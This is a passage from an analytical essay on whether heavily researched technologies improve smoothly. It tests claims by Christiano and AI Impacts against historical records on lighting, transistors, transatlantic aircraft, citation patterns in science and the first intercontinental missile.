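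The metrics also differ. A monitor's best resolution can stay the same for years while monitors steadily get cheaper. The record for the best product stays flat until somebody beats it, whereas an average price moves with every sale. Sood and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out minor improvements between steps.

The time period used to measure a jump also matters. If a lamp stays the same for 19 years and improves by 12 percent in the 20th, the last year's gain is more than four standard deviations above the yearly average. Normally distributed noise would produce a gain that large less than once in 100,000 years, and someone forecasting each year's progress would be badly wrong about that year. But AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of zero, because the lamp has only kept up with its long-term trend.

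The step data also contain some evidence about new technologies replacing old ones. LCD monitors first beat cathode-ray monitors on resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray monitors regained the lead for a few years before losing decisively in 2001. Inkjet printers had the lowest print resolution on the market when they arrived, and later became dominant. Both cases count against the idea that new technologies usually arrive far ahead, because the new technology improved visibly for years before it won, as Christiano would expect.

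A steadily improving technology can still transform a market quickly. Farmer and Lafond considered a rival energy source that costs a third as much as solar modules and never gets cheaper. If solar improves by 10 percent a year, it matches the rival's cost in about 11 years (ln 3 / 0.10) and costs half as much seven years later. A buyer who always chose the cheapest option would buy no solar for the first 11 years and then switch to it completely.

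### What the databases say about effort

Neither the cost forecasts nor the step model includes research spending. The nearest thing to evidence about effort is Sood and colleagues' finding that more competition between technologies, such as LCD and plasma screens, brought smaller steps and longer waits between them. They attributed this to a market's limited short-run supply of money and researchers, which leaves each technology a smaller share when there are more of them. If they are right, the smaller steps came from less effort per technology, so the result does not support the steady-effort claim.

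Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them, which is indirect evidence against the claim. They had predicted this partly because total research spending and the number of researchers have grown over time. More effort may therefore have made steps both larger and more frequent. But newer technologies also have better tools behind them and differ from older ones in many other ways, and the study cannot separate these influences.

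Benson and Magee (2015) made a more direct comparison in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*. They measured effort by counting American patents issued between 1976 and 2013 in the same 28 areas of technology that Magee and colleagues had studied. The counts ranged from 154 to 149,491 per area. The correlation between an area's patent count and its rate of improvement was 0.33, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 8.5 percent of the time. Benson and Magee called the lack of a clear relationship surprising.

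Patent counts account for about 11 percent of the differences in how fast the technology areas improved, but with only 28 areas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The test also uses only one total patent count per area, so it cannot show whether an area improved faster when more people joined it. Benson and Magee accepted that patent counts might be a bad measure of effort.

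The number of citations that an area's patents received in their first three years was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.76. Benson and Magee suggested that a growing stock of inventions and scientific discoveries is equally available to every area, and that areas differ in how well they can use it to improve performance. About 90 percent of patents' citations are to work outside their own area, which fits this idea. If progress depends mostly on work done elsewhere, the number of people working in an area will be a poor guide to how fast it improves, and perhaps also to how smoothly.

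The weak link between patent counts and speed of improvement also makes it less likely that well-funded fields look smoother than they are because jumps are measured in years. The weak link agrees with what Singh and colleagues found for a much larger set of technologies.

But Benson and Magee studied how fast technologies improve, and the steady-effort claim is about how smoothly they improve. A proper test would take each technology's noise, remove the part that its speed predicts, and see whether the remainder is smaller where research effort is higher. Farmer and Lafond's figures allow only a crude version of this test. Their four hardware technologies, all of which probably received heavy research, have an average K of 0.31, while the fitted line predicts 0.38 for technologies that fast. That would fit the steady-effort claim. But DNA sequencing was noisier than the line predicts, at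 0.83 rather than 0.66, and so were solar modules, at 0.15 rather than 0.10. With only six technologies and no funding figures, this comparison can't settle whether the claim is true.

### Large scientific fields

Scientific databases offer a much larger sample, although they record attention rather than performance. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by its number of papers per year and looked at how often new work displaced the old.

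The most-cited papers kept their rank longer in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers and compared the rankings in consecutive years. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order never changed, was 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1 percent of papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just below them received about 17 percent fewer.

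Chu and Evans proposed two reasons. First, readers with too many papers to follow rely on the famous ones, and authors learn to present their work as an extension of them. Second, new ideas compete for attention, so none of them has time to spread. They compared this to dropping sand on a pile. Grains that fall slowly can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other.

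If each leading paper that loses its place counts as a small jump, then large fields have fewer jumps, as the steady-effort claim would predict. But Christiano thinks a crowded field is smooth because people find and use every small improvement, while Chu and Evans think it is stable because people overlook new ideas, including good ones. Those overlooked ideas might even accumulate until somebody combines several of them and makes a sudden advance.

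In the same data, successful papers were rare in large fields, but they rose to the top more suddenly than in small ones. Among papers published in 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1 percent, the typical one took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than a year in a field with 100,000.

Field size has a weaker effect than these figures suggest, because fields also grow as they age. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans) makes the comparison within each field and controls for the passage of time. Publishing ten times as many papers then adds only 0.09 to the correlation between rankings, about as much as 15 years of aging. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, a little over a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74.

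Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, which is meant to show whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it:

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the sources. The study found that 49 percent of papers scored above zero in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, but only 13 percent did in fields publishing 100,000.

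This index has serious problems. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) showed that it falls toward zero as reference lists get longer, even if science does not change. When a paper lists more sources, a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of them, which raises B and C. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) identified a different error in a study that had reported a decline in disruption. A paper with no recorded sources has B and C equal to zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. In one large database, 97 percent of the papers with that score had no recorded sources, though most of those papers did list some in the original documents.

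Both criticisms concern changes over time, and Holst and colleagues were not writing about Chu and Evans. But large fields tend to be recent, with longer reference lists and more complete records, so the disruption results are unreliable. The rankings of leading papers are stronger evidence because they do not use the index. It still isn't certain that growth concentrates attention. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008), a reply to an earlier paper by Evans, reports that citations became less concentrated over the 20th century as science expanded.

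It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to technology. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the study's argument plausible for new theories but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning. Researchers can see that such a tool works, so it can spread quickly in a crowded field. Most metrics in the technology databases measure things that are closer to tools than to theories.

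### Which technologies leave long records

All the cost and performance databases favor technologies that succeeded, because people seldom keep yearly records of a product that nobody buys. Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by availability, and many of the chemical ones end around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Benson and Magee looked for long runs of data on as many technologies as they could find, according to *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*.

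The technologies with good records cover only a small part of invention. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers have measured rates of improvement for just over 30 areas, which together hold less than 15 percent of American patents. They have rarely measured software or clinical medicine. The measured areas also seem to improve unusually fast. The 28 that Benson and Magee used improve by 23 percent a year on average. Singh and colleagues estimated rates for 1,757 areas, and more than 60 percent of them were below 12.5 percent, according to ITIF (2020), an American think tank. A few very fast areas raise the 23 percent average, so the gap between a typical measured area and a typical area overall is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

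Benson and Magee explained part of this as Darwinian selection. Many technologies are in development at any time, but people mostly continue with those improving faster than the existing alternatives. The others do not attract further development, patents or researchers who study technological change. Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by removing technologies without a clear fall in cost, including American nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by an average of about 13 percent a year.

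The biggest gap in the evidence on whether steady research effort makes progress smoother is the lack of data on neglected technologies. A database made up mostly of successful commercial products has few of these to compare with heavily researched technologies, so it could show that well-researched products improve smoothly, but not that research is the reason.

The records also tend to begin after the most uncertain period is over. A price series cannot start until there is something to sell, and Sood and colleagues measured each technology relative to its first year on the market. If a new product is already ten times better than anything else when it goes on sale, its own series starts at that level and shows no jump. The old product's series may end a few years later. To find the jump, a researcher has to join the two records into one series for the task that both products perform.

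## Lighting and transistors compared in detail

Ships and superconductors differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of research effort. Two metrics of one technology differ in fewer ways. The price of light and the greatest intensity of light depend on much of the same science, and their records cover the same wars and booms. But far more people wanted cheap light than extremely intense light. If effort makes progress smoother, the price should have fallen gradually while the intensity record jumped. The transistor can instead be compared with the older device that did the same job for the same customers.

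### What people paid for light

Households buy candles, gas or electricity to get light. Lumens measure how much light a lamp gives off, with a wax candle giving about 13 and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700. The price of light is the price of the fuel divided by the lumen-hours it yields. In 2000, British electricity cost about 4 pence per kilowatt-hour and the average lamp produced 25,000 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, so a million lumen-hours cost about £1.60.

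Someone has to measure how much light older sources gave. In the mid-1990s, the economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light with a light meter, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1996) found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. An index that follows the price of fuel misses most of the improvement in lamps, so it could also miss a jump.

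Nordhaus also expressed the price in working time. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his figures for 1,000 lumen-hours as 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. That is an improvement of about 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 8 percent in the twentieth, though part of the improvement came from rising wages.

Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson first published a more detailed record for Britain in *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006). The prices below come from their later version, in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012). The last two columns use the standard formula for an exponential trend, the first with the prior rate measured from 1711 and the second with the rate of the preceding period alone.

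| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours, in 2000 pounds | Yearly improvement since previous row | Jump in years, using rate since 1711 | Jump in years, using preceding rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1711 | 15,000 | | | |
| 1750 | 14,500 | 0.1% | | |
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.2% | 634 | 634 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 2.2% | 109 | 44 |
| 1900 | 250 | 4.7% | 136 | 54 |
| 1950 | 18 | 5.3% | 71 | 6 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 3.9% | 20 | None |

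Each row of the table covers about half a century of progress, so its three large jumps were not necessarily sudden. If the fall between 1800 and 1850 was spread evenly, each year's price was only about two years ahead of the earlier trend. The 634-year figure is even less meaningful, because it depends on a period when the price hardly moved, partly because of taxes. Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, describe a candle tax that Britain introduced to help pay for the War of the Spanish Succession, which added about 10 percent to the price of light. The average price rose by nearly half between 1700 and the mid-1740s, so the prior rate partly reflects taxes and the cost of animal fat rather than improvements in lamps.

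The estimates are also uncertain. The 2005 version put the price in 1850 at £1,175, less than half the later figure. With that price and a trend starting in 1700, the step to 1850 grows from 109 years to about 206. Both versions show a change of pace that took a century or more.

A sudden jump would be hard to see in the price record anyway. Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* explains that the series weights each kind of lamp by its share of total lighting, then averages the result over five years. Suppose a new lamp provides light at a tenth of the usual price and gains 5 percent of the market each year. The average price falls by only 4.5 percent in the first year. So although the smoothed series is good evidence of what most people paid, it is weak evidence about inventions.

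### Gas and electric light

The history of each new lamp is more useful, because it shows how far ahead of existing lighting the lamp was when people started buying it. Gas lighting arrived in Britain in the early 1800s and was about twice as efficient as tallow candles. It spread quickly, and by 1823 all twelve British towns with more than 50,000 people had a gas supplier. By 1829 the country had 200. But pipes were expensive, and many households could not get gas until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. From the 1860s, poorer families bought kerosene lamps instead. Kerosene light was cheaper than candlelight from the start, but it never supplied more than a fifth of the market.

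Electric light took longer to replace gas. Arc lamps, which pass a current through a gap between two electrodes, were noisy, gave off unpleasant gases and were far too bright for a living room. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan introduced practical filament bulbs, which were dimmer, around 1880. The gas industry responded with the incandescent mantle, a fabric mesh that glows brightly in a flame and made gas lamps much more efficient. Tungsten filaments and cheaper electricity eventually made electric light cheaper than gas, but Fouquet and Pearson found that this happened only in the 1920s, more than 40 years after the bulb appeared.

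An observer could have watched the prices of gas and electric light converge, which is how Christiano expects a busy field to behave. The case counts against the new-use claim because electric light did not arrive far ahead on price. It fits the steady-effort claim only loosely. Competition between hundreds of gas companies and several bulb makers suggests a lot of effort, but none of these records includes research spending.

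### Light from each unit of energy

The average price of light doesn't show how well the best lamps performed, so efficiency is also a useful measure. *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, from Visualizing Energy, reports that British lamps became nearly 1,400 times more efficient from 1300 to 2000, while fuel became 10 times cheaper. Better lamps therefore accounted for most of the fall in the price of light.

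Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that the efficiency of candles rose from 28 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 to 80 in 1900, and that of gas lamps from 68 in 1800 to 880 in 1950. It concludes that switching sources brought larger gains than improving each one. This is true over the whole period, but the switch to gas was less abrupt than that suggests. The first gas lamps were only about twice as efficient as candles, and the rest of their advantage came from later improvements.

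Applying the standard formula to efficiency makes three switches look like jumps. The figures below combine these data with data from Fouquet and Pearson and from Nordhaus.

| New lamp | Compared with | Multiple | Earlier growth per year | Jump in years |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gas lamp, about 1800 | Average lighting | 1.9 | 0.3% | 221 |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1883 | Gas lamp | 9.3 | 1.7% | 130 |
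| Compact fluorescent, 1992 | Filament bulb, 1990 | 4.8 | 1.6% | 97 |

The gas lamp scores highest with the smallest improvement because lighting had been improving so slowly. The 1883 bulb raised efficiency from roughly 280 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour for gas to 2,600. (The gas figure assumes steady improvement between 1800 and 1950.) But this comparison leaves out energy lost at the power station. Steam engines of the time turned only 10 to 15 percent of the energy in coal into motion, so a kilowatt-hour of coal yielded at most about 390 lumen-hours of electric light. That is much closer to the figure for gas and helps explain why electric light was not cheaper.

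The jump in 1992 appears because the record leaves out other lamps. A compact fluorescent is a small version of the fluorescent tube, which General Electric began selling in 1938. By the late 1970s an ordinary 40-watt tube gave about 75 lumens per watt, slightly more than the 68 that Nordhaus recorded for the compact version. If tubes are included, the jump moves to 1938, when they gave perhaps three times as much light per watt as a filament bulb. Filament bulbs had been improving by about 2.7 percent a year since 1883, so the jump equaled roughly 40 years of progress at that rate.

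LEDs made no such leap. The first white LEDs, in 1996, gave about 5 lumens per watt, less than half as much as a filament bulb. They took years of improvement to compete with fluorescent lamps, and eventually became much more efficient than both. The price of light did not drop suddenly with LEDs either. Our World in Data puts it at £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, only slightly below its estimate of £2.50 for 2000, although the two figures come from different versions of the series.

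Fluorescent tubes are the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that steady research makes sudden jumps less likely. By the 1930s, large companies with research laboratories had been improving electric lamps for decades, and efficiency was one of their main goals. Even so, fluorescent tubes brought a jump equal to 40 years of progress at the earlier rate. That is far smaller than the jump of thousands of years for nuclear weapons, but it suggests that competition does not always keep the best product close to its trend.

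### The argon flash

Intensity is the power reaching each square centimeter, not the total amount of light, so one can raise it by making a stronger source or by focusing light onto a smaller spot. People lighting rooms usually tried to reduce intensity. In the early twentieth century, a bare carbon filament emitted at least 300 candlepower per square inch, while a frosted bulb emitted only 2 to 5, because the frosted glass spread the light over a larger surface and made it easier on the eyes.

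For most of history, the most intense light people could produce was focused sunlight. A lens cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the sun's surface, and in practice the limit is about half that. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* begins its record in 424 BC with a burning glass just strong enough to start a fire. The next entry is magnesium, which Humphry Davy isolated in 1808 and which burns with a bright white flame. The mercury arc lamps of the 1930s were brighter still.

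The next record came from the Manhattan Project. Physicists designing a plutonium bomb needed a very bright, very short flash to photograph implosions that lasted a tiny fraction of a second. They surrounded a high explosive with argon gas. When it exploded, the shock wave stripped electrons from the argon atoms, which gave off ultraviolet light as they recombined with the electrons. The surrounding argon absorbed this light and, because it takes little energy to heat, reached about 25,000 kelvin. Ordinary explosives, arc lamps and flash tubes reached only 4,000 to 5,000 kelvin.

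The intensity of an ideal hot object, meaning the power it radiates from each square centimeter, rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature multiplies the intensity by 16. The 45-fold gain in intensity that AI Impacts recorded for 1943 would need a temperature only 2.6 times as high.

Grace did not count this thousand-year jump as robust. The data included only three earlier points in more than two thousand years. Rick Korzekwa, the physicist who estimated the intensities, often had to infer them from other information, and nobody else on the team checked his inferences. The 1936 arc lamp could itself be a large jump if nothing had improved since magnesium, although AI Impacts thinks arc lamps had been improving gradually.

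The size of the jump also depends on where the trend begins. From 424 BC to 1943 the record grew by about 0.4 percent a year. But AI Impacts estimates that it grew by only 0.25 percent a year up to 1808, which implies about 2.7 percent a year between magnesium and the 1936 arc lamp. At this faster rate, the argon flash was still about 130 years ahead of the trend, so the slow earlier growth accounts for most of the thousand-year jump.

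### What lasers add

The record's growth between 1943 and 2008 came mostly from lasers. AI Impacts puts that growth at 190 percent a year, and Grace at 90 percent. The lower figure must be closer to the truth, because AI Impacts also reports that the best lasers are 16 orders of magnitude more intense than an argon flash, and a gain of that size over 65 years is about 76 percent a year.

A laser raises a material's electrons to higher energy levels, then uses the stored energy to amplify light passing through. The light is so orderly that a lens can focus it onto a tiny spot, and it can be squeezed into extremely short pulses. Hot objects cannot produce such light, so lasers broke with earlier physics much more than the argon flash, which was just a new way to heat a gas. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more from lasers.

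This is weak evidence that new physics does not cause jumps, because the test was very insensitive. For progress after the argon flash, AI Impacts took the rise from 1936 to 1943 as the new trend. That trend grew by about 72 percent a year, so the first laser had to beat the forecast more than 200-fold to count as even a ten-year jump. Measured against a slower trend, the same laser could easily have counted as a much larger jump.

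The early history of lasers fits the neglect claim better. Albert Einstein described the basic mechanism in 1917, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought someone could have built one by about 1930. When Theodore Maiman made the first working laser in 1960, the journal *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper, apparently because the editor saw it as more of the same. People called the laser a solution in search of a problem. After Maiman's laser, researchers rushed to improve the technology, and the highest intensity they reached doubled about every four months for the next fifteen years.

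### Why intensity jumped and price did not

Low effort is the best single explanation for the argon flash. Before 1943 the film and explosives industries had published papers on the need for short, bright flashes, but they mostly worked on convenience, repeatability and total brightness. During the Second World War the American military wanted powerful lights for spotting aircraft and bombing targets at night, and it too cared little about peak intensity. AI Impacts could not tell whether nobody had thought of setting off an explosive in argon or nobody had wanted a flash badly enough to do it. Either would count as neglect, and the evidence of neglect predates the jump.

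New physics explains less, since the argon flash used none. Slow earlier progress is only part of the explanation. The intensity record rose 45-fold in a single step, while the price of light fell at most 14-fold in any half-century in the table, and this comparison doesn't depend on earlier rates of progress.

Even so, comparing light intensity with price doesn't cleanly test the effect of research effort. Some of the contrast arises because the intensity record tracks the most intense source in the world, while the price series tracks an average of what people used. Many people were trying to improve lamp efficiency, yet the arrival of fluorescent tubes raised the efficiency record by as much as several decades of earlier progress. The argon flash also came from one of the most expensive research programs in history. Neglect may explain why nobody had made such a flash earlier, but it took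 a well-funded group with an unusual need to make one.

### The work behind the first transistor

The transistor was a sudden invention that came out of gradual work. Before transistors, engineers used vacuum tubes to amplify electrical signals and switch them on and off. A tube heats a metal surface until it releases electrons, then controls their flow through a vacuum. Tubes made radio, long-distance telephone calls and the first electronic computers possible, but they were bulky and hot, and they burned out.

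Telephone companies wanted better amplifiers and switches. AT&T needed thousands of amplifiers on its long-distance lines, and its exchanges depended on relays, mechanical switches that were slow and wore out. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director of AT&T's Bell Labs, hoped to replace the relays with electronic switches. Julius Lilienfeld had already applied for a patent on a solid-state amplifier in 1925, but nobody could make a useful one with the impure materials of the time.

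Wartime radar research solved part of this problem. Radar sets using very short wavelengths needed detectors that responded faster than ordinary tubes, and crystals of silicon or germanium did. The American radar program paid for research on purifying both materials, including work at Bell Labs and Purdue University. In 1940, Russell Ohl of Bell Labs had found that a piece of silicon with different impurities at each end produced a voltage when light fell on it. The piece contained the first known p-n junction, the structure that most later transistors depended on.

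In 1945 Kelly set up a group to study solids, with the physicist William Shockley as one of its leaders. Shockley's first design for an amplifier failed. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the crystal's surface were shielding its interior from the electric field meant to control it. Bardeen and Walter Brattain worked on this problem for more than a year. In December 1947 they pressed two closely spaced gold contacts onto a piece of germanium and amplified a signal. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, who had both worked on wartime radar in Germany, independently built a similar device in Paris in 1948. Because two teams succeeded so close together, it is unlikely that the invention depended on one lucky insight.

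Whether this field was crowded depends on how one defines it. Few people were trying to build solid-state amplifiers, but a large industry was trying to amplify and switch signals. Under Christiano's definition, the field is the task, so the transistor was a new method in a heavily researched field. In that case, if heavy research prevents jumps, the first transistors should have been only slightly better than tubes, or worse.

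### The first transistors and the tubes they replaced

Early transistors were worse than vacuum tubes on most measures. In 1953 the electronics company Raytheon sold its CK722 transistor to the public for $7.60, when a common tube cost roughly a dollar. By 1956 the transistor's price had fallen to 99 cents. Early point-contact transistors, the type that Bardeen and Brattain had invented, varied a lot from one to the next. They could amplify signals of up to about 10 million cycles per second, while tubes already worked at hundreds of millions of cycles per second.

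Early transistor computers were unreliable, even though transistors had no heated parts to burn out. Engineers at the University of Manchester built one of the first in 1953, with 92 transistors. An enlarged version, finished in 1955, still used a few tubes and ran for an average of only about an hour and a half before an error.

Power and size were the exceptions. A typical small tube used nearly two watts just to heat its metal surface, while a transistor could work on a few thousandths of a watt. The difference was smaller in complete machines. ENIAC, an American computer of 1945, used about 150 kilowatts for 18,000 tubes, or about 8 watts per tube. TRADIC, which Bell Labs built for the Air Force in 1954, used less than 100 watts for about 700 transistors, or about 0.14 watts per transistor. That is about 60 times less, though some 10,000 diodes, which are simpler devices, did much of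 TRADIC's switching.

The first buyers of transistors were willing to pay more for lower power use and smaller size. Hearing aids with transistors, some of which also used tubes, went on sale at the end of 1952, because smaller batteries were worth the extra cost. Pocket radios followed in 1954. Transistors therefore entered the market through features on which ordinary tubes did poorly, while tubes remained cheaper and faster for most other work. This partly fits the neglect claim, but makers of hearing aids had been shrinking tubes for years, and the best of those tubes used far less power than the ones in a computer, so the size of the jump depends on which tubes the transistor is compared with.

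### Did the cost of computing jump?

Computers let us judge the new device by what it could do for users. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared the cost of performing a standard set of calculations, starting with people working by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. There was a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when progress went from slow to extremely fast.

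The transistor cannot have started this change of pace, because relay and tube machines were already driving the improvement in the 1940s. Transistors did not replace tubes in commercial computers until the late 1950s, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, came later still.

Koh and Magee (2006), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, also compared machines by what they did rather than how they worked. Their measures included calculations per second per dollar and per unit of volume. They found continuous progress over more than a century, whichever device was dominant. Nordhaus's break is hard to reconcile with their steady curves in the 1940s, when there were few machines and their costs are uncertain. But neither Nordhaus nor Koh and Magee attribute the main acceleration to the transistor's arrival.

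A smooth curve can hide a large improvement from one machine to the next. In 1958 IBM delivered the 709, a large vacuum-tube computer. The following year it delivered the 7090, which had nearly the same design but used transistors. The 7090 was about six times faster and cost about half as much to rent, so it did roughly 12 times as much work per dollar. If computing per dollar was doubling every two years, this was only about six years of unexpected progress, too little to count as a moderate jump.

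The 7090, though, was more than eight times better than forecast, a greater surprise by that measure than the *Great Eastern*. The true figure may be lower, because the 709 was one of the last big tube machines and perhaps a poor bargain when it appeared, and faster memory also contributed to the 7090's speed. Still, a customer who rented a 709 in 1958 had good reason to regret it. Long-run curves with a few machines per year are not detailed enough to rule out jumps of this size. They show that the transistor caused no lasting break, but progress may still have been uneven from year to year.

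### The case for a jump

Sempere counts the transistor as a jump because it turned out to be better than the tubes it replaced. He makes a similar argument about the MOSFET, a kind of transistor that engineers at Bell Labs built around 1960. It was worse than existing transistors at first but much easier to shrink, and it later became the basis of nearly all computer chips.

He argues from what a technology makes possible. A tube needs a heater and a vacuum, so nobody could have put a billion tubes in a telephone. On this view, the jump happened in 1947, when the limit on future progress rose sharply, even if users noticed little for several years. This is a reasonable way to rank inventions in hindsight, but nobody could have measured the transistor's future potential in 1947, so it can't show how far the transistor was ahead of a trend.

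Realizing the transistor's potential also took an enormous amount of work. In 1952 Bell Labs began teaching other companies to make transistors for a $25,000 advance on royalties, and dozens of firms joined. They moved from point contacts to more reliable junctions and from germanium to silicon, then learned to print whole circuits at once. Research effort on chips rose another 18-fold after 1971. Transistors kept shrinking through a long series of improvements by competing firms, which could sell a chip even if it was only somewhat better than the last.

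## Aircraft, telegraphs and missiles put to new uses

Transistors could replace vacuum tubes one job at a time, starting with hearing aids, but airplanes could not replace Atlantic ocean liners gradually, because an airplane that can fly only halfway across is useless for the trip. The history of aircraft competing with earlier aircraft is therefore quite different from the history of aircraft competing with ships. If the new-use claim is right, the big jumps should be in the competition with ships.

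### Aircraft compared with other aircraft

Between 1903 and 1976, the speed record for piloted aircraft only once jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020). Governments and manufacturers spent heavily on aircraft for much of that period, and speed was one of their main goals, so this record fits fairly well with the claim that heavily researched technologies improve with fewer sudden jumps.

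The exception was the Fairey Delta 2 in March 1956. It raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, according to MiGFlug's *The British Jet That Flew Faster Than the Sun* (2026). The record had been growing by about 16 miles per hour a year, and the previous one was about half a year old, so the jump was:

(1,132 − 822) / 16 − 0.5 ≈ 19 years

This was only a 38 percent improvement. AI Impacts treated the trend as linear, but on an exponential trend starting from the Wright Flyer's top speed of 30 miles per hour, the jump shrinks to between four and five years of progress and no longer counts as a discontinuity.

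The jump came from a country that was trying to catch up. According to RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, Britain was far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s, and the Ministry of Supply ordered a research aircraft to help close the gap. The record's rules also made the jump look bigger, because they covered only aircraft that took off under their own power. The X-1A, an American rocket plane launched from a bomber, had already reached about 1,600 miles per hour in December 1953.

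AI Impacts measured a faster pace of 129 miles per hour a year for the following years. At that pace, the Fairey Delta 2's improvement would have taken less than two and a half years.

### The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. The fastest liner had averaged about 26. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts the flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend, which implies that liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. Many wartime fighters were faster than the Vimy.

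Grace attributes the jump to the minimum range an airplane needed to cross the ocean. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 26 knots, which liners did not average until 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first airplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a nonstop crossing required flying at least 1,600 miles.

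Over the next sixteen years, engineers increased the range and speed of airplanes. Comparing the Flyer's top speed with the Vimy's average gives a gain of about 5 knots a year. These gains didn't affect the Atlantic record until an airplane could cross the ocean, and then all sixteen years of progress in speed showed up at once.

If both technologies gain a fixed amount each year, the size of such a jump is:

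jump in years = lead at the start + years of waiting × (new technology's yearly gain / old technology's yearly gain − 1)

For the Atlantic flight this gives 6 + 16 × (5 / 0.22 − 1), or about 350 years. Each year of waiting added about 22 years to the jump. A crossing in 1907 would have been about 90 years ahead of the ships, and one in 1914 about 245. The jump could therefore have happened without any sudden advance in aircraft in 1919, as long as airplanes got faster much more quickly than ships did while airplanes still lacked the range to cross.

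The figure in years is also inflated because liners were getting faster so slowly. The Vimy was a little under four times as fast as the forecast for 1919, which is a smaller jump relative to the forecast than the *Great Eastern* made.

The flight changed little for ordinary travelers at first. Airships began carrying paying passengers across the Atlantic in 1928, at roughly twice the speed of a liner. Regular passenger service by airplane began only in 1939. A record of the fastest crossing open to paying passengers would show the increase in speed later and in more than one step.

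The Atlantic record also gives some evidence about attention. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. Between 1841 and 1909, their record jumped only once, by ten years, with the *Oregon* in 1884. After 1919, aircraft produced four more jumps of 19 to 25 years each. By then, people seem to have cared less about the Atlantic record itself. For example, the fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner came in 1979, in an airplane built in 1965, and the captain's account makes it sound unplanned.

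AI Impacts considers this weak support for the idea that metrics jump more when they receive less attention. The support is weak because the later records are also sparser. The researchers found no records for the fifteen years before Concorde's crossing in 1973, although they estimated that even if they had missed one by an ordinary jet, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead.

### A missile that had to be fast

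Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by crewed aircraft. That August the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that it flew at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. By Grace's figures, missiles like it cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

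An airplane's speed and range are partly separate, so a slow airplane with enough fuel could have crossed the Atlantic. A slow ballistic missile could not. It burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts, like a stone after someone throws it, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. For a launch at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the formula is:

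horizontal speed = √(g × range / 2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. A range of 1,600 miles (2,575 kilometers) requires a horizontal speed of about 3,550 meters per second (6,900 knots), which would still have been more than 300 years ahead of the trend. A missile less than 100 years ahead would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and AI Impacts calculates that it would then have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometers.

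Physics therefore guaranteed a large jump if missiles crossed the ocean while aircraft were still as slow as they were in 1957. But if aircraft had improved faster, or rockets more slowly, the two might have reached similar speeds before a missile could make the crossing.

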